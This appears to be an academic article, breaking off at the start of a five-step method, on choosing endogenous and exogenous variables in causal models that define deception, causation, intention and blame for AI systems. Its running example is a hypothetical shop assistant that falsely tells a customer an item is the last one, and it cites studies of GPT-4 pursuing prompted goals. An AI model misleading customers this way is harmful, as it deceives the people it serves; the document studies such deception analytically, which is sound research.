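# Choosing endogenous and exogenous variables when modeling deception by trained AI systems

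## Causal models, deception and the parties behind an AI system

A causal model describes a situation using variables and equations that fix how some of the variables depend on others. The modeller divides the variables into endogenous and exogenous ones, and this division is called the model's partition. The equations determine the values of the endogenous variables, and one can ask what would have happened had those values been different. Exogenous variables get their values from outside the model, and the modeller takes them as given. Computer scientists and philosophers use causal models to judge whether one event caused another and whether someone intended an outcome, and some now use them to define deception by AI systems.

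Dividing variables into endogenous and exogenous is harder for an AI system than for a lying shop clerk. One organisation trained the system, a business gave it instructions, and the system produced the misleading sentence. A modeller can treat each of these contributions as fixed or as something that could have been different. That choice can change the verdict on who caused or intended the false belief.

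### Who trains, who instructs and who deploys

A shop's AI assistant runs on a language model, a program with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that takes in text and outputs text piece by piece. The developer is the organisation that trains the model by setting its parameters. It first adjusts them until the model predicts a very large body of text well. It then fine-tunes the model, adjusting the parameters further with example conversations and with rewards, which are numerical scores used to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The operator is the business that deploys the model. Operators usually leave the parameters unchanged and write a system prompt, a standing text that the model reads before a user's messages. One company can be both developer and operator. The parameters no longer change by the time a customer types a question. *From Deceptive Outputs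 to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) explains that the model's state then depends only on the text it has processed so far. That state yields a score for each possible next word or word fragment, and a selection step, which is sometimes random, picks one. The developer therefore influences the conversation through the parameters, and the operator influences it through the text.

Fine-tuning or a system prompt can give a language model something that works like a goal. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) tested this on OpenAI's GPT-4 in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. When a user wrote that he might be having a heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told him to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. When the same message added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. The paper interprets the first answer as aimed at getting the user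 to medical help, and connects that aim with OpenAI's fine-tuning for helpfulness and harmlessness. In a second test, the researchers used a system prompt to give GPT-4 the goal of making the user say "banana". GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit, stopped once the user had mentioned a banana, and kept hinting when the user mentioned an apple.

Such behaviour does not establish that the goal is the model's own. Shkolnikov compares the model to a person who reads out a misleading script. The listener may be deceived, but the strategy came from the script. The same caution applies to patterns that a model picked up in training. Still, Shkolnikov's definition of deceit requires an intent to mislead but allows the objective behind it to come from outside the system, so an instructed assistant can count as deceitful.

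### The shop's assistant

Suppose an online shop has forty of some item in stock. A customer asks the AI assistant how many are left. The assistant has the stock figure but replies that this is the last one, and the customer believes it.

Four variables describe the case, each with two possible values.

| Variable | Whose it is | Value 1 | Value 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T, training reward | the developer's | rewards sales | rewards accuracy |
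| S, system prompt | the operator's | reads "close the sale" | neutral |
| D, message | the assistant's | falsely, "this is the last one" | gives the true stock, forty |
| B, false belief | the customer's | thinks it is the last one | has no such belief |

In fact, T = S = D = 1. The customer believes the message about the stock, so B = D = 1. The assistant knows the stock level, which is exogenous throughout.

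The sale is worth 10 if B = 1 and 2 if B = 0. A customer who fears missing out buys at once, while one who knows that forty remain may leave to think about it, so the 2 can represent an average over those who come back and those who don't. Since the developer rewarded sales, we can use the same two numbers as the assistant's payoff. This is a modelling assumption that treats the assistant as though it chose whichever message has the higher payoff.

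### Equations, contexts and interventions

The equations in a causal model have a direction and are called structural equations. In B = D, the message D determines the belief B, so changing the message changes the belief, but changing the belief does not change the message. A causal model consists of exogenous variables, endogenous variables, a range of possible values for each variable, and a function for each endogenous variable that gives its value from the values of the others. Most work on causation uses only acyclic models, in which the endogenous variables can be ordered so that none depends on a later one. A context (some papers write "setting") assigns a value to every exogenous variable. In an acyclic model, solving the equations in order for a given context gives exactly one value for each endogenous variable.

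An intervention sets an endogenous variable to a chosen value, regardless of its usual causes, by replacing the variable's equation with that value. The notation X ← x means "set X to x". The intervention B ← 0 describes a customer who, for example, sees the warehouse count and so never forms the false belief. The payoff drops to 2. The message stays at D = 1, meaning the assistant has still written something false, because an intervention changes only what lies downstream of it.

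Interventions apply only to endogenous variables, though introductions to the subject can blur this. In *Pearl on Actual Causation*, Hitchcock (2021) intervenes on a variable he has just called exogenous, then notes in a footnote that the full model would make it endogenous, with some exogenous factor as its cause. The strict usage fits Halpern's (2018) distinction in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, where exogenous variables are roughly those we choose to take as given and endogenous variables are those we consider modifiable. Halpern also regards the choice of model as to some extent subjective.

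When a model includes parties who make choices, its endogenous variables divide further into decision, chance and utility variables. A named party chooses the value of a decision variable in light of its payoffs, which the utility variables record. A chance variable follows an equation, and no party in the model chooses it. It need not be random, despite the name, and the equation B = D involves no randomness. A decision variable has no equation until the party adopts a policy, a rule that turns what the party observes into an action. D is the assistant's decision variable, and the assistant's policy takes the stock level and the system prompt as inputs. Training shapes that policy, which a model can represent with a separate variable called a mechanism variable.

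### Actual causes

Lawyers often test for causation by asking whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's act. The lie about stock passes this test. Under the intervention D ← 0, the equation gives B = 0, meaning that without the lie there would be no false belief. So D = 1 is a but-for cause of B = 1.

The but-for test breaks down when a backup is waiting. In the standard example Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's arrives first and shatters it, and Billy's would have shattered it a moment later. Without Suzy's throw the bottle would still have broken, yet hardly anyone would deny that she broke it. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, two computer scientists, proposed a more permissive test in 2001 and revised it in 2005. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, simplified it again. On this modified version, X = x is an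 actual cause of an outcome φ, in a given model and context, if three conditions hold:

1. X = x and φ both happened.
2. For some other value x′ and some set W of endogenous variables, setting X to x′ while holding W at its actual values w makes φ false. In symbols, [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ.
3. X is minimal. If X stands for several variables, no smaller selection of them meets the first two conditions.

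The second condition is the main test. To apply it to the bottle example, one adds a variable for each rock hitting the bottle. Suzy's rock hits if she throws, Billy's hits if he throws and hers does not hit, and the bottle shatters if either rock hits. In the actual context, Billy's rock does not hit. If one holds that fact fixed and removes Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is an actual cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because if one removes it, the bottle still shatters whichever actual facts one holds fixed. If W is empty, the second condition reduces to the but-for test, so every but-for cause passes it.

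The modified test holds other variables only at their actual values because earlier versions let a modeller set them to values they never took, which made some odd things count as causes. In one of Halpern's examples, an assassin decides at the last minute not to poison a victim's coffee, a bodyguard puts in an antidote anyway, and the victim lives. If the modeller may suppose that the coffee was poisoned, the antidote counts as a cause of survival. Under the modified test, the antidote is not a cause by itself, although the antidote and the missing poison together are. Halpern does not claim to prove that this definition is right, and says that the most one can do is show that a definition is useful.

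Joint causes of this kind will arise when modeling the developer and the operator. Halpern illustrates them with a forest fire, lightning and an arsonist's match. If the fire needed both, each is a cause by itself. If either would have been enough, neither is a cause by itself under the modified test, but the pair is a cause and each is "part of a cause". The reward T and the prompt S could stand in either relation to the lie, provided that both are endogenous. The story leaves open whether the assistant would lie about stock only if it was both trained for sales and told to close the sale, or whether either would be enough.

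### What counts as deception

Causation alone is not enough for deception. Shkolnikov imagines a program that flips one coin to decide whether to announce a trade on insider information and another to decide whether to say it will admit the trade. A quarter of its outputs combine the trade with concealment and look deceitful, but the program does not select concealment for its effect on anyone. Definitions that aim to exclude such cases add a condition about intention.

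Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, state one for causal games, which are causal models in which several parties have decisions and payoffs. One party deceives another about a proposition φ if:

1. the deceiver intentionally causes the target's decision;
2. the target has a false belief about φ;
3. the deceiver does not believe φ.

Under a behavioural definition of belief, a party believes φ if it acts as though it had observed that φ is true and would have acted differently had it observed that φ is false. Applying this definition doesn't require looking inside a machine for a mental state.

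Their own example shows how the parts work together. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and knows which. It defends or retreats. An opponent sees the move but not the type, and wants to attack only a weak signaller. The signaller gets 2 for escaping attack, plus 1 for the move that suits its type (defending if strong, retreating if weak). In equilibrium it always defends, and the opponent attacks only if it retreats. So when the signaller is weak, the opponent still holds back. It would also have held back if it had seen that the signaller was strong, and would have attacked if it had seen that the signaller was weak, so it falsely believes that the signaller is strong. The signaller does not believe this. The signaller also bluffs intentionally, in order to prevent the attack. Always defending gives it an average of 2.9, compared with 2.8 for honest signalling,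 but if the opponent were certain to hold back whatever happened, honesty would give it 3 and it would have no reason to bluff.

Some definitions of deception leave out intention. *AI Deception* (2025) defines deception by its causal effects, counting a signal as deceptive if it systematically induces false beliefs that change the receiver's actions in the signaller's favour. This is easier to test for than intention, and it would cover the shop's assistant if the lie were a regular practice. However, it does not distinguish a party that misled somebody on purpose from one that merely profited, and when an assistant, an operator and a developer are all involved, that distinction is most of what one wants to know. Many authors offer less than either definition. Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026), in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, cite an earlier review of 18 papers on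 deceptive algorithms in games, 39% of which gave no formal definition of deception.

### The intention test

The first condition depends on intention, whose definition is disputed. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) lists consensus on a formal definition of intention in AI as an open problem, and recalls that researchers who wrote a well-known textbook on multi-agent systems called the attempt "the road to hell". The definition that best fits causal models comes from *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018). Under this definition, a party acts for the sake of an outcome if, with that outcome guaranteed, some alternative action would have served the party at least as well.

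To write this down, let EU(a) be the expected utility of action a, averaged over the models and contexts that the party considers possible. Let REF(a) be a reference set of alternatives to a. For a set O′ of outcome variables, let EU(a′, O′ ← o′ₐ) be the expected utility of doing a′ while holding O′ at the values it would have had under a. A party that does a intends to affect the variables O if some set O′ that contains O meets two conditions:

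(a) EU(a) ≤ max EU(a′, O′ ← o′ₐ), with the maximum over all a′ in REF(a);

(b) EU(a) > max EU(a′, O″ ← o″ₐ), with the same maximum, for every strict subset O″ of O′.

Part (b) is the minimality condition. For the shop's assistant, a is the lie D = 1, the only alternative is the truth D = 0, and the candidate set is {B}. Lying earns 10. Telling the truth would also earn 10 if the customer still held the false belief, so (a) holds (10 ≤ 10). The only strict subset of {B} is the empty set. With the empty set, no outcome is guaranteed, so telling the truth earns 2 and (b) holds (10 > 2). The assistant therefore intends to affect the customer's belief.

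The minimality condition excludes side effects from what an agent intends. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine that Louis plants a bomb to kill Rufus, who stands between him and an inheritance, at a table where Rufus is lunching with Sibella. If Rufus's death were guaranteed, Louis would have no reason to plant the bomb. Guaranteeing both deaths would also stop him, but that set is not minimal, so he does not intend Sibella's death. If Louis instead gains 50 units of utility from each death, guaranteeing only one still leaves him 50 to gain from the bomb. Both deaths must be guaranteed to stop him, so the minimal set contains both, and he intends to affect both. This is why the test allows a set O′ that is larger than O.

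The modeller has some freedom in choosing the reference set. If only two actions are possible, the set can contain only the action not taken. If there are more, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest including a default such as doing nothing, or whatever society would regard as the moral choice, and they show that the verdict can depend on which of these the modeller includes. They also hold that a party with only one possible action did not perform it intentionally.

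So far the test identifies which variables a party intends to affect, but not which outcomes it intends. A surgeon who performs a risky operation intends to affect whether the patient lives, but does not intend the patient's death if it happens. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore add that the intended outcome is the best, by expected utility, among those the party thinks possible under its action. This changes nothing in the shop example, since the lie can only lead to B = 1.

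Ward and colleagues found a flaw in that last step. A recommendation algorithm might gain whenever a user keeps watching, and gain most if the user fell asleep with the app running, which it cannot bring about. Under the "best possible outcome" rule, the algorithm intends the user to fall asleep, but does not intend the outcome it did cause, in which its addictive videos hook the user. Ward and colleagues instead define intentions in terms of outcomes in particular contexts. They hold an outcome at its actual value only in a chosen set of contexts, let it vary as usual in the rest, and require both the set of variables and the set of contexts to be minimal. This excludes any context where the party's choice makes no difference to the outcome. If some customers had misread the product page and never looked at the assistant's reply, they would hold the false belief whatever the reply was, so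 the assistant would not have intentionally caused it in their case.

Ward and his co-authors prove that if a party intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the party's own causal model. The shop example is consistent with this, since the assistant intentionally causes B = 1 when the stock is forty, and D = 1 is a but-for cause of that outcome.

The first condition in the definition of deception concerns what the target decides, but B is a belief, so this result does not yet meet the definition. We can add a variable for the customer's purchase, set it equal to B, and make the payoff depend only on the purchase. Guaranteeing the purchase is then enough to make honesty as good as lying, and so is guaranteeing the belief, because the purchase follows from it. Each passes the test by itself, so the assistant intends both, and the shorter model with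 B alone is adequate. The other two conditions are plainly met, so the assistant deceives the customer.

With a real system, the hard part is knowing which causal model the party is using. Ward and his co-authors also offer a behavioural test, in which an observer guarantees an outcome and watches whether the system changes what it does. When they asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, it complied, but it refused when the user added that he already knew how to make C-4. Read naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him, but it is at least as likely that the added sentence alerted the model to the text's subject or changed how it weighed being helpful against being harmless. The shop example avoids this difficulty only because the story stipulates that the assistant knows there are forty in stock.

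## What changes when a variable is treated as background

An event usually has far more but-for causes than an investigation can use. In *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl (2013) give the example of a lightning bolt that starts a forest fire. The fire would not have happened without oxygen in the air, dry wood, or even the Big Bang. They make such conditions exogenous, so that the model takes them as given. The shop's lie has similar background conditions. Without electricity or a product page, the customer would not have believed that one item was left, but nobody wants to list either as a cause. Treating the training reward T and the system prompt S as background is harder to justify, because the causal model then can't identify the developer's or the operator's contribution as a cause.

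### What an exogenous variable cannot be

In the modified test for actual causes, the candidate cause X and the set W, which the modeller holds at its actual values, both consist of endogenous variables. An exogenous variable therefore cannot be a cause or part of one. Ibrahim and Pretschner (2020) state this explicitly in *From Checking to Inference* and treat exogenous variables as given information. An exogenous variable also cannot belong to W, but this does not affect the result, because the context already fixes every exogenous variable at its actual value. Both exclusions hold because an intervention replaces a variable's equation, and exogenous variables have no equations.

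An exogenous variable cannot be an action either. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner represent an agent's action with a special endogenous variable whose values are the actions open to the agent. In one of their examples, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless an agent pulls a lever to divert it to a side track, where it will kill one. An exogenous variable determines whether the agent pulls the lever, but the pull itself is endogenous.

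Intended outcomes have to be endogenous for two reasons. First, the intention test guarantees an outcome by intervening on it, which again requires an equation to replace. Second, Ward and colleagues prove that a party does not intentionally cause an outcome that would have been the same under every policy, and nothing a party does in the model can change an exogenous variable. Since the stock level is exogenous, the model correctly rules out the assistant intending that there be forty in stock.

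These rules are easy to break by accident. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner do so in an example from the philosopher Frankfurt. Jones poisons Smith, but if he had not, a third man, Black, would have persuaded Jones to shoot Smith instead. They list the poisoning as an exogenous variable and then set it to 0 to show that it caused Smith's death. The usual repair is to add an exogenous variable for whatever moved Jones to act and make the poisoning endogenous, with an equation that copies the new variable. The conclusion still holds. Likewise, wherever T or S is endogenous below, it has the equation T = U_T or S = U_S, where U_T and U_S stand for whatever led the developer to choose that reward and the operator to write that prompt.

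Leaving a factor out of the model also keeps it off the list of causes. Halpern (2018), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, points out that if a model of Sam's lung cancer has no variable for smoking, nobody using that model can conclude that smoking caused it. But if S is exogenous, it still appears in the equations, so a modeller can calculate what the assistant would write in a context with a neutral prompt. If S is missing, the equations describe the assistant only under this one prompt, and a reader may not notice that there was a prompt.

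### Background, chance or decision

A modeller can treat the system prompt as an exogenous variable, an endogenous chance variable, or a decision by the operator. If the prompt is exogenous, it is part of the circumstances in which the assistant wrote its message. If it is a chance variable, it has an equation, S = U_S, and one can ask what would have happened with a neutral prompt, so S = 1 can be a cause of the false belief. But one still can't ask what the operator intended, because no party in the model chose the prompt, and so there are no alternatives or payoffs to compare.

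The operator is a candidate for intent only if S is modelled as its decision variable. The modeller then has to name the operator as the party that chooses S, list the prompts it could have written, and say what it gains from each result. The intention test, applied to these payoffs, may still come out negative. A decision variable is also endogenous, so S = 1 is still a possible cause. The training reward T can have the same three statuses, with the developer in place of the operator.

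A party named in the model also needs at least two possible actions. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say that whether someone with a gun to his head intends what he does depends on how one models his possible actions. He did not intend it if complying was the only feasible action, but he did if he could have refused and accepted the consequences. The same question would arise for an operator that pasted in the only prompt its supplier allowed.

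Ward and colleagues restrict their definition to models with a single decision variable, so it does not cover a model in which the assistant chooses D and the operator chooses S. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also use one action variable, but say that one could add a variable for each agent without affecting the framework. Ward and colleagues also require the exogenous variables to be statistically independent of one another. This matters if one company both trains the model and writes the prompt, because a company that wants sales will probably push for them in both places. T and S would then be correlated, so they could not both be exogenous. The model would need an endogenous variable for something that influences both, such as the company's sales strategy. Halpern and Pearl do not require independence, and in one of their examples a single exogenous variable determines what two arsonists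 do.

### Four models of the same lie

How much the status of T and S matters for causation depends on how the two combine. Suppose the assistant lies (D = 1) only if the developer rewarded sales (T = 1) and the operator told it to close the sale (S = 1), so that D = T AND S. In a second version, either condition is enough, so that D = T OR S. In both versions T = S = 1, the assistant lies, and the customer believes it. Each equation describes a policy the assistant has already adopted, so D can have an equation here and still be the assistant's decision variable when we ask what it intended.

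D = 1 is a but-for cause of B = 1 in every model, because B = D. When T and S are both endogenous, T = 1 and S = 1 are each but-for causes by themselves in the AND version. The intervention S ← 0 gives D = 1 AND 0 = 0, which removes the false belief, and T ← 0 has the same effect.

In the OR version, S ← 0 gives D = 1 OR 0 = 1, so the customer is still misled. Holding other variables at their actual values does not change this, because T = 1 still produces the lie, and holding D or B at 1 preserves what the test is meant to remove. So S = 1 is not a cause by itself, and neither is T = 1. Setting both to 0 removes the lie, and since neither change is enough alone, the pair is minimal and counts as one joint cause.

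The table gives the causes of B = 1 in all four models, leaving out the trivial result that B = 1 causes itself.

| Model | Causes if D = T AND S | Causes if D = T OR S |
|---|---|---|
| T and S both exogenous | D = 1 | D = 1 |
| Only S endogenous | D = 1; S = 1 | D = 1 |
| Only T endogenous | D = 1; T = 1 | D = 1 |
| T and S both endogenous | D = 1; T = 1; S = 1 | D = 1; the pair (T = 1, S = 1) |

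In the AND column, each party is listed as a cause exactly when its own variable is endogenous. In the OR column, holding training fixed removes the operator from the causes, even though the prompt is still endogenous and open to intervention. Holding the prompt fixed removes the developer. An operator could therefore say correctly, within its own model, that the assistant would have lied whatever the prompt was. The developer could say the same about training, and the two claims together would leave only the assistant as a cause.

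This happens because treating T as background means holding it at its actual value in every test. S has no influence on T, so testing S alone would have left T at its actual value anyway, and the result for S alone cannot change. However, the modeller can no longer consider any candidate cause that includes T. S = 1 is still a cause in the AND version, where it was a cause on its own. In the OR version it was only part of a joint cause with T, which is now excluded.

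If T is exogenous, the operator's prompt is not a cause under Halpern and Pearl's original definition of actual cause either. That older definition lets a modeller set other variables to values they never took, so it counts each of two arsonists' matches as a cause by itself even when either would burn the forest down. By the same reasoning, S = 1 would be a cause in the OR version if T and S were both endogenous, because the prompt makes the difference when T is set to 0. But setting T to 0 is an intervention on T, which is not allowed when T is exogenous.

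Adding variables for how the lie came about can change the last row of the OR column. Halpern shows this with the forest fire, by adding variables that record whether the lightning alone, the match alone or both together started it. For the shop, let R₁ = 1 if T = 1 and S = 0 (training alone led to the lie), R₂ = 1 if T = 0 and S = 1 (the prompt alone did), and R₃ = 1 if T and S are both 1. The assistant lies if any of the three is 1. In the actual case, T and S are both 1, so only R₃ is 1. If we hold R₁ at its actual value of 0 and set S to 0, all three are 0 and the assistant tells the truth, so S = 1 is a cause by itself. T = 1 is also a cause by itself, because the assistant tells the truth if we hold R₂ at 0 and set T to 0.

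Halpern regards this as a feature, because someone who includes such variables evidently cares how the outcome came about, not only whether it did. He also considers a one-sided version that is more troubling when two companies are in dispute. Suppose the modeller adds only R₁ and uses the equation D = S OR R₁, which gives the same message as before for every combination of T and S. S = 1 is still a cause, because D depends on S when R₁ is held at 0. But T = 1 is no longer even part of a cause. With the prompt in place, the assistant lies whatever the developer did, and the pair T = 1 and S = 1 fails minimality because S = 1 is enough alone. The developer's choice is therefore not counted as a cause even though T is endogenous, so checking which variables are exogenous is necessary but will not catch every way of leaving a party out.

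### Degree of responsibility

Calling something "part of a cause" leaves open how large a part it was. Hana Chockler and Halpern proposed a number for this, the degree of responsibility. In the version for the modified test, each member of a cause X has degree

1 / (|W| + |X|),

where |X| is the number of variables in the cause and |W| is the size of the smallest set that one has to hold fixed for the test to succeed. A variable that belongs to no cause has degree 0, and a but-for cause has degree 1.

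If Mr. B beats Mr. G by 6 votes to 5, each of his six voters could have changed the result alone, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1. If he wins 11–0, six voters would have had to switch to change the result, so each of the 11 has a degree of 1/6.

*Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (Woydt, Kersting and colleagues, 2026) applies the formula to a forest fire with the same two structures as the shop. When lightning and arson are both necessary, each has degree 1. When either is sufficient, they form one joint cause with nothing held fixed, and each has degree 1/(0 + 2) = 1/2. So with T and S both endogenous, the developer's reward and the operator's prompt each have degree 1 in the AND version and 1/2 in the OR version. The lie has degree 1 in both. These degrees are not shares of a fixed total, so it would be a mistake to divide a bill for damages in proportion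 to them.

The degree of 1/2 is more stable than the description of the cause. With the variables R₁, R₂ and R₃ added, S = 1 is a cause by itself, but the test has to hold one variable fixed, so the degree is again 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. The original definition gives the same result, because one other variable has to change before the lie depends on the prompt. However, the degree changes with what counts as background. If T is exogenous, the operator's degree in the OR version falls from 1/2 to 0.

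If a modeller treats six of the votes in the 11–0 election as background, Mr. B already has his majority, so the other five voters each have degree of responsibility 0. If only five votes are background, the remaining six voters together form a cause and each keep a degree of 1/6. In the 6–5 vote, by contrast, any majority voter whose vote remains endogenous still has degree 1, no matter how many of the other majority votes the modeller treats as background.

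### Background that varies

An exogenous variable can take different values in different contexts, and a modeller can assign probabilities to those contexts. Suppose the operator runs many shops, half of them use the prompt "close the sale", and T = 1 in all of them. In the AND version, customers form the false belief in exactly the shops with that prompt. If S is exogenous, the model represents this pattern and predicts how often customers are misled, but it never counts S = 1 as a cause of any one customer's false belief.

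Randomness inside the assistant is exogenous too. Ward and colleagues require policies to be deterministic, so they represent a party that randomises by giving it a private random seed, which is an exogenous variable. A language model that sometimes lies, depending on how it samples the next word, would get such a seed. In the causal model, the draw that produced the lie then cannot count as one of the lie's causes.

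A probability distribution over contexts is useful when an investigator does not know the values of the background variables. Suppose that either T = 1 or S = 1 is enough for the lie, and that the operator's prompt set S = 1. The modeller treats T as exogenous and thinks there is a 0.8 probability that the developer rewarded sales (T = 1). The prompt is a but-for cause only if the developer did not reward sales, so the probability that it caused the false belief is 0.2.

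Chockler and Halpern use the same kind of average to define a degree of blame, which is the degree of responsibility that an agent should expect to have given what it knows, or what it ought to know. Their example is a firing squad of ten marksmen, only one of whom has live bullets, and none of whom knows which. The one with live bullets has degree of responsibility 1 for the prisoner's death and the others 0, but each has degree of blame 1/10. For an operator that is 80% sure that the developer rewarded sales, the OR version gives a degree of blame of

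- 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 if T is exogenous;
- 0.8 × 1/2 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6 if T is endogenous.

Nothing about the operator's knowledge or conduct differs between the two lines. Only the status of somebody else's variable does.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure of blameworthiness avoids this particular dependence. If the alternatives are equally burdensome to the agent, the measure is the probability of the outcome under the chosen action minus its lowest probability under any alternative. The customer is certain to be misled if S = 1 and has a 0.8 probability of being misled if S = 0, so the operator's degree of blameworthiness is 0.2. It is the same whether T is exogenous or endogenous, because the operator cannot influence T in either case.

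But this stability has a drawback, because the measure takes the other party's conduct as given in every model. If the operator is certain that the developer rewarded sales, and the developer is certain that the operator will write "close the sale", each has blameworthiness 0 in the OR version. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner worry about the same result for fishermen who exhaust a fishery when each justifiably believes that the others will overfish anyway. They suggest assessing the fishermen as one collective agent, whose blameworthiness is close to 1, and then perhaps dividing that blameworthiness among the individuals by degree of responsibility. Applied to the shop, this would treat the developer and the operator as one party that could have chosen both T = 0 and S = 0. That party would have blameworthiness 1, and the developer and the operator would each have degree of responsibility 1/2.

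### The assistant's intention when training and prompt are fixed

When T and S are both treated as background, only the assistant makes a choice in the model. With T and S fixed at 1 and D as the assistant's decision variable, the earlier calculation still applies. Lying yields 10, telling the truth yields 2, and telling the truth when the customer is guaranteed to hold the false belief anyway yields 10, so the assistant intends the false belief. Making T or S endogenous would not change these three numbers as long as T and S both stay at 1, because the test varies only the assistant's message and the customer's belief.

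Under the formal definitions, an assistant can intend its message even if its training and prompt together determine that message. In the trolley example, too, an exogenous variable determines whether the agent pulls the lever, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner still treat pulling it as an action that the agent can intend. They set aside the philosophical question of free will and assume that agents always have choices. The test requires that D = 0 be a possible value of D, so that one can ask what the assistant would have gained from it. If a modeller insists that the false message was the only one available under this prompt, then D has only one possible value and the assistant does not intend the lie, just as the person with the gun to his head does not intend to comply if compliance is his only feasible action.

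If T and S vary, the assistant may intend to cause the false belief in only some contexts. Suppose that all four combinations of T and S are equally likely, that the assistant follows the OR policy, and that the payoffs of 10 and 2 apply wherever it lies. It then lies in three of the four contexts and gains 8 in each, so its expected payoff is 6 higher than if it always told the truth. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, one may guarantee the false belief in selected contexts only. Each context in which the false belief is guaranteed reduces this difference by 2, so always telling the truth does as well as the OR policy only when the belief is guaranteed in all three. The assistant therefore intentionally causes the false belief in each of those three contexts, but not where T = S = 0. Under the AND policy, it does so only where T = S = 1.

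Fixing T and S fixes the payoffs that the modeller ascribes to the assistant, as well as the circumstances of the lie. The 10 and the 2 are the assistant's payoffs only because the developer rewarded sales and, in the AND version, because the operator also asked for a sale. If the developer had rewarded accuracy and the operator had written a neutral prompt, the payoff would depend on whether the message was true, regardless of what the customer believed. Ward and colleagues prove that a party can intentionally cause an outcome only if a path of causal arrows runs from its decision through the outcome to its utility. With an accuracy payoff, no arrow leads from B to the utility, so an assistant that still wrote "this is the last one", perhaps through some fault, would not have intended the false belief.

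So "the assistant intended the false belief" is conditional on the payoffs that this training and this prompt gave the assistant. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner supply these payoffs through a utility function alongside the causal model, as part of what the agent brings to the situation, and no variable in the model explains it. Ward and colleagues put utility variables inside the model, where a modeller could draw an arrow from T to the payoff to show what the developer contributed. If T is exogenous, the test gives the same result in either framework, and the model cannot represent the developer's reward as something that anyone chose.

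### Changing the background instead of the equations

So far, we have assumed that supposing something different means replacing an equation. In *Causal Models and the Logic of Counterfactuals*, Vandenburgh argues that we should instead evaluate sentences of the form "if A were the case, then C would be" by keeping the equations and changing the values of exogenous variables. On his account, the sentence is true if C holds after every minimal change that makes A true, where a minimal change is one with no unnecessary parts.

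His main example is another firing squad. If a court orders an execution, a captain signals, two shooters fire and the prisoner dies. Suppose that none of this has happened. The sentence "if the first shooter were to shoot, the captain would have signalled" sounds true, since the shooter fires only on a signal. The standard method makes it false, because an intervention that sets the shooter to "shoots" cuts the link with the captain, who still has not signalled. On Vandenburgh's account, the only way to make the shooter fire is to change the court's order, which also makes the captain signal. He cites experiments in which people reason backwards from effects to causes in this way. His account also covers sentences with logically complex conditions, which many causal accounts do not.

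In the shop example, the difference appears even when T and S are both exogenous. On the standard method, the sentence "if the assistant had told the truth, the prompt would have been neutral" is false, because the intervention D ← 0 leaves S at 1. On Vandenburgh's account, the answer depends on how T and S combine. In the AND version, changing either T or S is enough to make the assistant truthful, and the sentence is false because changing T leaves the prompt as it was. In the OR version, the only minimal change sets both T and S to 0, so the sentence is true.

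It would also allow the but-for question to be asked about exogenous variables. In the AND version, "if the prompt had been neutral, the customer would not have been misled" is true even when S is exogenous. A but-for test built on this reading would therefore put the operator's prompt in the first row of the table, where the standard definition allows only the message. Such a test extends Vandenburgh's proposal, which gives truth conditions for sentences but does not define actual cause. The choice of background variables would still affect the results. If one adds an exogenous variable for the chance that the assistant gives the true figure regardless of training and prompt, changing that variable alone makes the assistant truthful. "The prompt would have been neutral" is then false in the OR version as well. Vandenburgh makes the same point about a shooter who might fire without a signal.

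The proposal causes more trouble for the intention test, which needs the payoff from telling the truth while the customer still holds the false belief. With B = D, no assignment of exogenous values produces D = 0 and B = 1 together, so on Vandenburgh's account every claim about what would then happen is vacuously true, including the claims that the payoff would be 10 and that it would be 2. Adding an exogenous variable for customers who misread the product page makes the combination possible. But some of the minimal changes that produce it would make the assistant truthful by changing its training or its prompt. The test would then no longer compare two messages from the same assistant, and an assistant with different training may have different payoffs. For questions about intent, this is a strong reason to keep interventions that replace equations, whatever the best account of ordinary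 counterfactual sentences is.

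## How to decide what to hold fixed

The division into endogenous and exogenous variables can remove a party from the list of causes, so a modeller needs reasons for it that don't depend on the verdict anyone hopes for. In *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, Halpern and Hitchcock (2010) accept that there is no uniquely correct set of variables, but they still expect the modeller to justify the choice, as a lawyer who blames an accident on faulty brakes must do in court. They argue that a poor choice leads to wrong or misleading predictions about interventions.

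The five steps below apply that idea to deciding which variables are exogenous and which are endogenous. Step 2 follows from the meaning of "exogenous", and Ward and colleagues' definition of intention requires step 3. The other three steps are good practice.

### Step 1: State whose conduct is in question

In an example from Halpern and Hitchcock, a traffic engineer blames an accident on the design of the road, an educator on poor driving lessons, a sociologist on the pub near the highway, and a psychologist on the driver's recent breakup. Each answer is reasonable, and each comes from a different choice of variables. So the modeller should first say which party the inquiry is about and make that party's choice a decision variable (S for the operator, T for the developer).

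The intention test has nothing to compare for a party that has no decision variable in the model, so it will find no intent however much that party stood to gain. Modelers can check for this mistake by varying the party's payoffs. If no payoffs would produce a finding of intent, the party's choice is probably missing from the model.

The values each variable can take matter too. Halpern and Hitchcock describe soldiers who obey any superior officer and, when orders conflict, obey the highest-ranking one. If the variables for the sergeant and the major allow only "order to march" and "no order", the model cannot represent a conflict, so it cannot show that the major's order prevails. Each variable needs a third value for some other order. In the shop, S is either "close the sale" or neutral, so the model cannot show what happens when the operator prompts an assistant trained to sell to give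 exact stock figures. S needs a third value if the complaint is that the operator should have written such a prompt.

### Step 2: Check that nothing in the model affects the background

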